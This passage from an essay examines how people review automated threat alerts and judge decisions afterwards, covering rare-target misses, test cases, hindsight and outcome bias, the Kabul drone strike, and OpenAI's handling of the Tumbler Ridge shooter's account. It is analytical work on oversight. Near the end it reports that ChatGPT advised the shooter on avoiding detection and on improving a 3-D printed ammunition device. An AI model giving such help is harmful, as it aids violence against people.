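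*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) did measure error. It gave the test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, the public switched to a wrong AI answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Those percentages are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 18% and 8% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

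The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure appears to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right, since the totals match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore may not indicate widespread distrust of AI.

Training could plausibly explain the cadets' advantage, especially as they switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, a distinction the public didn't make. But cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The Patriot crews' training also showed that military training doesn't always encourage doubt.

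### Rare threats

A reviewer who does well in a test with many threats may do badly at work, where there are few. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the same effect in airport screeners.

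One explanation for missing rare targets is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of these misses to drifting attention. Sometimes people also get so used to pressing the "nothing there" button that they press it before they have finished thinking. An undo button is a simple way to let them correct this mistake.

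The rarity of each kind of threat also seems to affect whether reviewers catch it. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who still recognises handguns may therefore miss a weapon that turns up once a year. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

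In the million-case example, 0.9% of alerts are real threats, close to the lowest rate tested in the 2005 experiment. If reviewers cancelled 30% of the real threats instead of 10%, they would confirm 63 instead of 81. The 27 they cancelled and the ten the software missed would leave 37 of the 100 threats unanswered.

That may be too pessimistic, because an alert usually marks the suspicious object, whereas people in the experiments had to find it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 people searching for rare letters. The participants missed 32% of the targets, and in just over half of those misses they never looked at the target. A box around the object should prevent many of these misses, but it can't help a reviewer who looks at a weapon and fails to recognise it.

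A very precise classifier rarely raises false alarms, so a reviewer who has approved 200 correct face matches in a row may well approve the next one too quickly. The search experiments didn't test that situation, but the risk is a good reason to measure how reviewers handle rare false alarms as well as rare threats.

### Known threats in the stream

Airports in many countries use Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one immediately learns that it was a test. Because the airport knows which images contain inserted threats, it can measure the share each screener misses, which it can almost never do during ordinary work. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below the standard must take remedial training.

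The tests may also make screeners better at finding real threats. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Detection improved and false alarms remained rare when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a known T, each followed by feedback, among 250 ordinary ones. In the eye-tracking experiment, which had two targets, the share of targets found rose from 68% to about 76%. The extra displays seem to help mainly by making the target feel more common, rather than through the feedback.

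The benefit did not extend to a different target. When people searched for both T and O but every inserted case was a T, they got no better at finding O. A school that tests its reviewers only with pictures of handguns should not expect them to improve at spotting knives.

Other studies found less benefit from inserting known threats. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier experiments in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these bursts also increased false alarms. Inserting known threats is therefore better supported as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to improve them.

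In the million-case example, checking 100 test threats at three minutes each takes only five hours. If reviewers cancel ten of them, the organisation can be 95% confident that the true cancellation rate is between about 5% and 18%. Measuring one reviewer's rate that precisely would take 100 tests for that person alone.

Using test cases to keep reviewers alert takes more time. Adding 1,000 test cases would take 50 hours and raise the share of threats in the stream from 0.9% to almost 10%. If the miss rate then fell from 30% to 16%, as the 2005 results suggest it might, reviewers would catch about 13 more real threats, at roughly four hours each. That is less than the 22 hours per extra threat from lowering the threshold, but the estimate holds only if the test cases resemble the real threats.

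The test cases should include harmless objects that have fooled the software, or reviewers could score perfectly by approving everything. They should also come through the same cameras and at the same quality as real alerts, so that reviewers can't recognise them as tests. The system has to stop each test after the reviewer's decision and before anyone else receives it, because an approved test could otherwise send armed police to a school. The tests cover only the alerts that reviewers see, so finding threats the classifier missed requires a separate sample of unflagged cases.

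### A machine as second reviewer

A second machine can check 10,000 alerts in the time a person needs for a few, and it isn't affected by boredom. For example, a security team might have a language model read each alert with the surrounding computer logs and close the alerts that look harmless. But the second machine may make the same mistakes as the classifier.

Suppose the second machine approves 20% of the first one's false alarms when their errors are unrelated. Now suppose that for a share s of those false alarms, both machines are fooled by the same thing. The share approved becomes

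s + (1 − s) × 0.2.

If s is zero, about 2,000 of the 9,999 false alarms survive. If s is one half, 60% survive, or about 6,000.

The face-recognition study offers slight evidence that such overlap is real. Each of the four algorithms compared about 2.2 million pairs of different people, and Edakoth and colleagues listed each algorithm's three highest-scoring false matches at the strictest level. Three pairs each appeared on two algorithms' lists. If the errors had been unrelated, the chance of even one shared pair would have been about one in 40,000. The overlap probably occurred because some people look alike, which would produce false matches in a fifth algorithm as well.

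A second machine's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor measure of its value as a reviewer. A buyer should run it on cases the first machine got wrong and count how many it corrects. The second machine should also have evidence that the first lacked. A language model that reads only the first machine's summary can't notice what the summary leaves out, but one that reads the original logs might. The buyer should also ask which underlying model each machine uses, because products from different companies may share one.

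The second machine can do less damage if it is allowed to reopen alerts but not close them. In the example, reviewers cancel about 8,000 alerts, nine of which are real threats. If the machine sent back 5% of the harmless ones and six of the nine threats, rechecking those alerts would take about 20 hours. A different person should recheck them, because the reviewer who cancelled an alert is likely to make the same decision when shown the same picture.

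## Reviewing one decision after the facts have changed

An airport can score its screeners on test images because it knows the right answers in advance. With a real alert, people may not learn the right answer until hours or months after the decision, when a gun turns up in a locker or police find that a student was holding a bag of crisps. Someone then has to judge whether the reviewer made a mistake or had bad luck, while knowing something the reviewer didn't.

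### The decision record

A fair judgement depends on what people and software wrote down before the outcome. Suppose a school's gun-detection software flags a student on a rainy morning and a reviewer cancels the alert. A useful record of that decision might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | No. 1187, east entrance, camera 14, 7:41:08 a.m. |
| Input as received | Six seconds of video, stored at original quality |
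| Software | Version 4.2, score 0.71, threshold 0.60 |
| Screen as shown | One still, cropped to the object, with no score |
| Time spent | Opened 7:41:20, decided 7:41:39, with 31 alerts waiting |
| Decision | Cancel |
| Reason | "Long and dark, probably an umbrella. Raining." |
| Dissent | Second reviewer, 7:41:50: "Handle looks odd. I'd phone the office." |
| Available but not consulted | Rest of the video, camera 15, school office |

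The organisation needs the original video because a compressed copy can hide details that the reviewer saw, and an enhanced copy can reveal details that the reviewer couldn't have seen. It also needs the software's version number, because running the old video through newer software shows only what the newer software would do. If the classifier is a language model, it may give different answers to the same conversation on different runs, so the organisation has to keep its original answer and the instructions it was given.

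It is easy to forget to save a record of what the user saw on the screen. At Kenwood High School, the principal reported having missed the cancellation while looking at the alert on a phone. An investigator with only a log of sent messages would see that the cancellation had gone out and could conclude that the principal had ignored it.

Spending ten seconds typing a reason for each of the 10,089 alerts in the million-case example would add 28 hours of work. An organisation can avoid most of that by offering buttons for common reasons, such as "laptop" or "umbrella", and asking for a sentence only when the reviewer is unsure, disagrees with a colleague or passes the alert on. Reviewers can press a button without thinking, so the time they spend on each alert is a useful check on the reasons they select.

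The software can log which views a reviewer opened. The list of everything else the reviewer could have consulted should exist before a shooting, because afterward people can always think of another camera to check or another person to ask.

### Keeping records and deleting data

Almost everyone in these records has done nothing wrong, and many are children. The GDPR forbids organisations from keeping identifiable data longer than its purpose requires, and a large store of student pictures may attract thieves. But an organisation that deletes everything after a month can't review a decision that turns out badly in the second month, or help someone it wrongly stopped prove what happened.

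The district can reduce the conflict by keeping some parts of the record longer than others. Baltimore City's 4,200 alerts a day make 756,000 in a 180-day school year. The district could keep full records of the alerts that led to anything more serious than a bag check, plus a random 1% of the rest, or about 7,500 records. For the others, it could delete the images after a few weeks and keep the times, scores and decisions without names. Someone might still be able to link the remaining data to a student, through a timetable for instance, so it needs a deletion date too.

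A complaint, an injury or a lawsuit should suspend deletion of every record connected with the case. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim. It also allows people who need the data for their own claims to ask the organisation to keep it but stop using it for other purposes.

Footage the software never flagged is harder to deal with. Deleting it immediately protects the most people, but nobody can then find out why the software missed a gun. Keeping it for a week would let reviewers examine threats that come to light quickly, but it would also mean storing footage of everyone who walked past in that time.

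### The order of a review

At noon on the day of alert 1187, a teacher finds a hunting rifle in a student's locker. The reviewers' supervisor realises that the rifle may have been the "umbrella".

The supervisor should first save the evidence by suspending deletion, copying the logs held by the software company and the police, and asking the company to keep version 4.2, which it might otherwise replace that night. Everyone involved should write down what they remember before they watch the video or talk to each other.

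The supervisor then reconstructs the morning minute by minute, with a separate column for each person, because the system may have held information that nobody had seen. At 7:41:39 the system had six seconds of video, but the reviewer had seen one still image. The supervisor should work forwards from before the alert and stop at each decision to establish what that person knew. People who start from the rifle and work backwards tend to notice only the clues that point to it.

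Next, the supervisor judges the decision on that knowledge. Suppose the still, the rain and the school's history of false alarms justified a 1% chance that the object was a gun. With the costs used earlier, sending armed police makes sense only above about 33%, so the reviewer was right not to send them. But a phone call to the office costs about 5, and if the call would have settled the question, it was worth up to 1,000, which is 1% of the cost of a missed threat. Cancelling without phoning was therefore a mistake, even if the object turned out to be an umbrella.

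The review should judge the rule separately from the reviewer's decision. If managers had told reviewers to clear each alert in 20 seconds and given them no phone number for the office, the reviewer followed a bad rule and the managers are responsible for it. The review should also separately assess the information the reviewer was given. The software had recorded video but displayed a single picture, a fault that the company could fix for every school at once. Even if no one made a mistake, the outcome determines what the district owes anyone who was harmed and how urgently it has to act.

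The best-known format for such reviews comes from the US Army, which introduced it in the 1970s. It drew on the group interviews that the historian S. L. A. Marshall held with soldiers after battles in the Second World War. The wording varies, but the standard questions are:

1. What did we set out to do?
2. What actually happened?
3. Why did it happen?
4. What will we keep, and what will we do differently next time?

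The format became routine at the National Training Center in California, where units fought mock battles with lasers while instruments recorded who had hit whom. Soldiers of all ranks discussed the results and used the recordings to correct their memories. The questions help people learn from an event they all took part in, but they are less suited to judging one person's decision, because everyone already knows how the battle ended. To judge a decision, the organisation should also ask what each person knew and expected at the time, and answer from the decision record.

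### Sound decisions and good outcomes

Judging decisions separately from outcomes gives four combinations. For an alert like no. 1187, they are:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | The reviewer phones the office, and staff find an umbrella | The reviewer phones the office, and staff look but are fooled by a rifle in an umbrella sleeve |
| Unsound decision | The reviewer cancels without phoning, and the object is an umbrella | The reviewer cancels without phoning, and the object is a rifle |

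Unsound decisions with good outcomes get the least attention. If reviewers cancel 100 alerts like this one without phoning, and 1% of the objects are guns, about 99 of those decisions will end harmlessly. A district that investigates only bad outcomes will therefore see the habit in about one of the 100 cases, and may blame one unlucky person for something that everyone does. If managers punish sound decisions that have bad outcomes, reviewers learn to protect themselves by approving every alert.

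### Hindsight bias

Keeping the decision and the outcome apart is difficult, because knowing how something ended changes how likely the ending seems to have been. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a paper from 1975, describes the first experiments to measure it. Students in Israel read short accounts of four little-known events, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn how the event had ended. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence reporting one of four possible endings, three of them false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account. These are the results for one run of the Gurkha story, with about 20 students in each group:

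| Ending | Estimate without knowing the ending | Estimate after reading that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 comparisons across the events, students judged an ending more likely if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the ending also affected which facts they considered important. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated the importance of British officers' learning caution "only after sharp reverses" at 5.78, compared with 4.28 among students who did not know the ending. In the same way, once the rifle has been discovered, the note "Handle looks odd" will seem decisive, although reviewers may have written similar notes about hundreds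 of umbrellas.

Instructions barely reduced the gap. It was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and 8.7 points when he asked them to predict what uninformed students would say, which is close to the task of someone judging a reviewer's decision. People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. When later asked to recall their answers, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A reviewer's honest recollection therefore can't replace a reason written at 7:41.

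Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect in the experiment in which people were told to ignore what they knew, the more relevant one for after-action reviews. For one of the failures, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) concluded in *Hindsight Bias* that the original has low replicability. The other found no statistically significant difference, which can also happen when an effect exists but the sample is too small to detect it. The bias is probably real, but the figure of 10.8 points is too uncertain to rely on.

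The size of the hindsight effect is especially uncertain for rare threats. In the 1975 data, learning of an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it, which can also be described as an increase of 10.8 percentage points. If the reviewer's evidence supported a 1% chance of a gun, doubling the odds would raise a review panel's estimate to 2%, while adding 10.8 points would raise it to almost 12%. A panel that estimated 12% would blame the reviewer for not taking steps that make sense only above 5% or 10%. The least likely ending in the experiments had an initial estimate of about 6%, so the data can't show which calculation is more accurate for a 1% risk.

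### Outcome bias

People judge a decision by its result even when they know exactly how risky it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy. The operation killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The risk was 8% in both versions, so hindsight about probabilities can't explain the difference.

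The effect appeared even though each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven showed the bias too. In another experiment, people rated a man's decision to accept a sure $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. They rated it lower if they learned that he would have won the gamble. Reviewers face the same kind of judgement when they cancel an alert and a threat later comes to light.

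Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. This gap is wider than the one in the 1988 study, but the two are hard to compare because the designs differ. A review panel is more like the participants in the later study because it sees only the outcome that occurred.

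The participants in 2023 also disagreed with the earlier students about the principle. Most thought that the outcome should count. Only 44 said that it definitely or probably shouldn't, and their ratings still differed by 0.75 points. Members of a review panel may not accept the distinction between a bad decision and a bad result, so an organisation should explain it before they start.

Those participants weren't entirely wrong, because an outcome can be fair evidence when the panel doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose careful reviewers cancel 10% of the real threats they see, careless ones cancel 40%, and one reviewer in ten is careless. After a reviewer cancels one real threat, the chance that this person is careless is

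(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 31%.

One miss is a good reason to look at the reviewer's other work, but careful reviewers make more than two-thirds of such misses. If the same reviewer also cancels the next real threat, the chance that they are careless rises to 64%. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes are most informative when little else is known or when people have a motive to lie about what they knew. A good decision record lets the panel rely less on outcomes.

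### Reviewers who don't know the ending

Asking people to ignore an outcome does little, so an organisation should hide the outcome from some reviewers. It can mix alert 1187 with nine similar alerts that ended harmlessly and ask ten reviewers from another district to decide each one. They should have the same screen and time limit as the original reviewer. At three minutes per alert, this takes five hours of reviewer time in total.

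If seven of the ten reviewers also cancel alert 1187 without phoning, retraining one person is unlikely to prevent the next miss. With so few people the estimate is rough, and the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The test can show whether the decision was unusual, but agreement doesn't prove it was sound, since the reviewers may all have learned the same bad habit.

The test reviewers may be more alert than the original one, because they know they are being tested and may suspect that one of the alerts preceded a disaster. Threats are also more common in the test, at one in ten alerts, than at work, which weakens the low-prevalence effect. Slipping the old alert into another district's ordinary stream, with the same safeguards as for other test alerts, would be more realistic. Changing names and places helps, but reviewers may still recognise a notorious case, such as the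 account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so sometimes only people who haven't followed the news can judge it blind.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI safeguards, used blind review to settle disputed labels. Software and human labellers each judged whether 600 chatbot responses gave real help with a harmful request, and they disagreed on 84. Reviewers then relabelled those 84, seeing the request and the response but neither earlier verdict. They reversed 18 of the original human labels, which reduced the software's estimated miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%.

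Nobody rechecked the 516 responses on which the software and the labeller had agreed, so any error they shared stayed in the data. Because the second review covered only disagreements, each label it changed made the software look better, and agreement rose from 86% to 89%. An organisation that re-examines disputed alerts could easily copy this weakness by accident, so it should also recheck a random sample of undisputed ones.

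### The law on hindsight

Courts have their own rules against judging people's decisions by facts they learned only afterwards. The leading American case is *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, went into a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, to buy orange juice for an insulin reaction, but hurried out when he saw a long queue. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers handcuffed Graham, and he had a broken foot by the time they learned that nothing had happened in the shop.

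In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges must assess an officer's use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, not with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight", and must allow for split-second decisions. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Court added that judges can't look only at the moment of danger, because earlier events may affect whether the officer's response was reasonable. For the same reason, an after-action review should cover events before the alert.

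The military equivalent is the Rendulic rule. Lothar Rendulic commanded German troops who destroyed homes across northern Norway as they retreated in 1944, expecting Soviet forces to pursue them, but no serious pursuit came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg thought the destruction had probably been unnecessary, but acquitted Rendulic of that charge because the situation as it appeared to him could have justified an honest belief that it was needed. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.

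A rule based only on honest belief gives people a reason not to look for more information. Britain and several other countries have since stated that they will judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In alert 1187, the reviewer honestly believed that the object was an umbrella but had a second camera and a telephone available, so the choice of rule matters and the last line of the decision record could determine the outcome.

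The main objection to these standards is that they can excuse everyone involved while the system stays faulty. An analyst can reasonably rely on the database, and a commander can reasonably rely on the analyst. Many of the people who handled the Minab target may have acted reasonably too. Fischhoff anticipated part of the answer by arguing that it is unfair to condemn people for errors in a fallible system without also improving the system. The legal standards are for deciding whether to punish a person, and an organisation can continue its inquiry after that. A finding that everyone acted reasonably before a disaster is a strong reason to examine the rules they were following.

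Some people would punish bad outcomes regardless of what the person knew, because that gives everyone a reason to take more care. Baron and Hershey think this makes some sense when outsiders can't find out what the person knew. That argument is weaker where a decision record exists, and fear of punishment may lead people to write less in it.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On August 29, 2021, during the American evacuation from Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The dead included Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and three of his children, according to CIVIC (2021), a civilian-protection organisation. The strike team believed Ahmadi's car was part of an imminent attack. People made this judgement from drone video and intelligence reports, without a threat classifier, so the case shows how the review of a human decision can go right or wrong.

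Central Command investigated first. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a second review from outside the chain of command, and it reached largely the same conclusions, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the second review. His team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), and examined the strike team's communications and the data it had used. Said acknowledged that he had weeks to study material that the strike team had to interpret within hours. Judged by the order of steps above, the second review started well.

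Said's investigation found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence, and he called the strike an honest mistake. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he attributes the mistake to "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. The causes included poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, analysts wrongly concluded that a package loaded into the car contained explosives. Said left discipline to the chain of command, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one.

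The hardest evidence to judge was a video. CBS News reported that it showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but that Said was certain no one had noticed the child at the time. Investigators who know that children died will look for them in the video, so finding one is weak evidence that the strike team should have done so. Said's team could have tested this by showing the video once, at normal speed and among similar recordings, to analysts who knew nothing about the strike. If most of them had spotted the child, the strike team's failure would look like a lapse, perhaps caused by its conviction that it was watching an attacker. Otherwise, the fault would lie in a procedure that relied on people noticing a child in two minutes of video.

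Said recommended changes to the system, including giving someone in each strike team the job of challenging the others' assumptions. But he also described the strike as "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that the findings raise questions about the methods behind the whole programme. CIVIC likewise blames long-standing policy. Their objection is persuasive on confirmation bias, because people can misread a package even without the unusual time pressure of the evacuation, and the same mistake could occur in strikes that nobody has investigated.

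Few strikes get that kind of scrutiny if officials believe they succeeded. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first called this one "a righteous strike", then a "horrible tragedy" on September 17, Coffee or Die reported. In the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union asked how many other people the military had killed through the same bias. Said's review covered only this strike, so it couldn't provide that number.

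Records from the day later contradicted the first official account. After a lawsuit, Central Command released 66 redacted pages of its investigation to the New York Times (JURIST, *New York Times releases redacted US military report*, 2023). According to Truthout, the pages showed that analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead. Hours after the strike, officials were still publicly saying there were "no indications" of civilian casualties. Said's full report remained classified, so outsiders could not check the reconstruction or the verdict.

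The Los Angeles Times reports that the Biden administration responded to the Kabul strike by building up the Pentagon's capacity to prevent civilian harm. Excusing individuals should lead to this kind of change to the system. But Hegseth cut the units responsible for this work before the strike on Minab.

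## A worked review: the account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Said's investigators could interview the people behind the Kabul strike and study the messages they sent. An outsider reviewing how OpenAI handled one ChatGPT account in June 2025 has only the company's statements, press reports that rely on unnamed sources, and allegations that no court has tested.

On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were the user's mother and 11-year-old brother, five pupils at the local secondary school and a teaching assistant. OpenAI had banned the account eight months earlier without telling the police. Hindsight makes earlier signs look clearer than they were, so a fair review has to separate what OpenAI's staff knew in June 2025 from what they could have found then and what emerged later.

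### What the staff knew in June 2025

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canadian ministers 16 days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". According to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, the company's threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

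Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, says the user had described gun violence over several days and about a dozen OpenAI employees examined the messages. Some saw a possible real threat and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the standard for a referral. The company's leaders decided against one.

The lawsuits describe a clearer warning. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (OPB, 2026) quotes one family's claim that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". That phrase may only be a category name, which wouldn't show that the messages contained a plan. The article also reports families' allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a political strategist, overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British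 Columbia sued in September 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports the province's claim that the reviewers concluded the user posed a credible risk and recommended a referral. The province says their superiors rejected that conclusion, whereas the Journal described the staff as divided.

The messages would help to settle this, but OpenAI has given them only to the police. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI refused the province's request to see them. The fullest public description is in Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), which relies on three unnamed sources and on parts of the chat history that its reporter read. It reports that the user later told ChatGPT that the ban had resulted from a scenario in which the user attacked a famous mall. The user also claimed that the scenario wasn't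 real. If this is accurate, the staff had seen a target and probably a means, and may have lacked only a date. But this is the user's own summary, and the attack took place somewhere else.

### What they could have found

According to the province's complaint, OpenAI had the user's name, email address and general location. The privacy policy that applied in Canada allowed the company to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but did not require it to.

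After the shooting, people found that the user had made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting, had posted pictures from a shooting range, and had claimed to be experimenting with 3-D printing a bullet cartridge. OpenAI's investigators might have found some of this by searching the web, if it was already online in June 2025 and they could connect it to the account. It is not publicly known whether they searched.

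Police officers had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms from it. No web search would have revealed this. Because OpenAI could not see the police records and the police could not see the chats, neither could have combined the evidence unless one had contacted the other.

Combining the messages with police records can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the messages alone supported a 1 in 500 chance of an attack, and flagged users who go on to attack are 20 times as likely as other flagged users to have had police remove guns from their home. Finding such a record would raise the chance to about 4%. Both assumptions are invented, and the real factor could be much smaller, since most people the police visit over their mental health never attack anyone. Still, checking police records doesn't disturb anyone at home, and it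 can lower suspicion as well as raise it.

The province claims that one phone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but it is much less certain that a call would have prevented the attack, because the police already knew the user, had taken guns away for a time, and would have had to keep the user from getting weapons for the next eight months.

### What emerged later

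OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return failed here, and the company discovered the user's second account only after the shooter's name became public. According to Mother Jones, the user opened it soon after the ban and, until the day of the attack, used it to discuss guns, explosives and becoming notorious. ChatGPT also gave the user advice on avoiding detection. A second article by the magazine, in November, described advice on improving a 3-D printed ammunition device, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

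The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that Mother Jones did not disclose its sources for the September article. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions, so the public has neither a confirmation nor a detailed denial.

These later chats can't count against the decision in June, because the user hadn't written them yet, but they show that OpenAI needs to review a longer period than the few days around the ban. Mark Follman, the magazine's reporter, says in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) that the company has not told him whether its systems flagged the second account and, if they did, how anyone responded. The remedy depends on the answer. If the software never flagged the account, a lower standard for calling the police would not have brought it to a reviewer.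 If the software flagged it and a reviewer dismissed the alert, OpenAI needs to examine the instructions and evidence that reviewer had, including whether the screen showed the earlier ban.

### The decision and the rule

OpenAI's decision in June is easy to defend on imminence. An attack eight months later is not evidence that one was imminent in June, and a reviewer who applied the rule as written could reasonably have stopped there. Credibility is harder to judge without the messages. If the leaders overruled their reviewers to protect the company's image, as the families allege, the decision was unsound whatever the messages contained. Internal emails could settle whether they did, but OpenAI has asked the court in California to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, so the emails may not come out soon.

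The rule was harder to defend than the decision. It required a danger to be both credible and imminent, so a user who might well attack someone next year got the same response as one who had merely broken the product's rules. A ban stops someone from using the product but does nothing about guns at home. The company also can no longer see what the person is doing, unless it can recognise their next account.

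OpenAI's decisions in similar cases help show whether this one was unusual. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also summarises the Journal's reporting, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 where staff discussed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referrals. OpenAI had told the police about a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It decided not to report a teenager in Texas who had role-played shooting classmates and had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. Employees know of no violence by him since.

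Based on the published facts, the Texas chats contained more concrete signs of danger than the messages OpenAI saw from Tumbler Ridge in June 2025. A review process that starts only after a death would never examine the Texas decision, although that decision may have been the worse of the two. The employees who wanted to call the Canadian police now appear to have been right about the Tumbler Ridge user, but judging their skill would require knowing what happened with every user they wanted to report, including those who did nothing.

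### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's criteria now allow a referral even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. In the February letter, O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that the government had not yet seen a detailed plan for doing this, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

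O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the banned account if it discovered the account today. This may well be true, but whoever made that judgement knew what the user had done. People who have not followed the case could test the statement by reviewing the June messages blind. O'Leary also wrote that the work with experts had begun "several months" earlier, which probably means before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, applying them to accounts banned under the old ones might have led to a referral in time.

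On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The Journal had put the earlier number at about 15 to 30 a year. At 200 a quarter, the annual total would be 800, roughly 27 to 53 times as many. Looser criteria are a likely reason, but better detection and user growth could account for part of the increase.

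The October announcement also adds milder steps. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. These steps need less evidence than a referral to the police, though an automatic pause will also affect novelists and frightened people.

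### From one miss to a lower threshold

The Tumbler Ridge case alone doesn't show that the old threshold was too high. Any threshold that spares most harmless users will miss some attackers, so one miss would be likely even if OpenAI had chosen well. The choice of threshold should depend on how many more attackers OpenAI would find with a lower one, and how many more harmless people it would expose to the police.

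Suppose OpenAI bans 10,000 users in a year over violent content, and ten of them will go on to attack someone. The table compares a strict rule with two possible results of loosening it. All the numbers are invented except the totals of 25 and 800 referrals, which roughly match the reported rates.

| | Referrals | Attackers referred | Attackers missed | Harmless users referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
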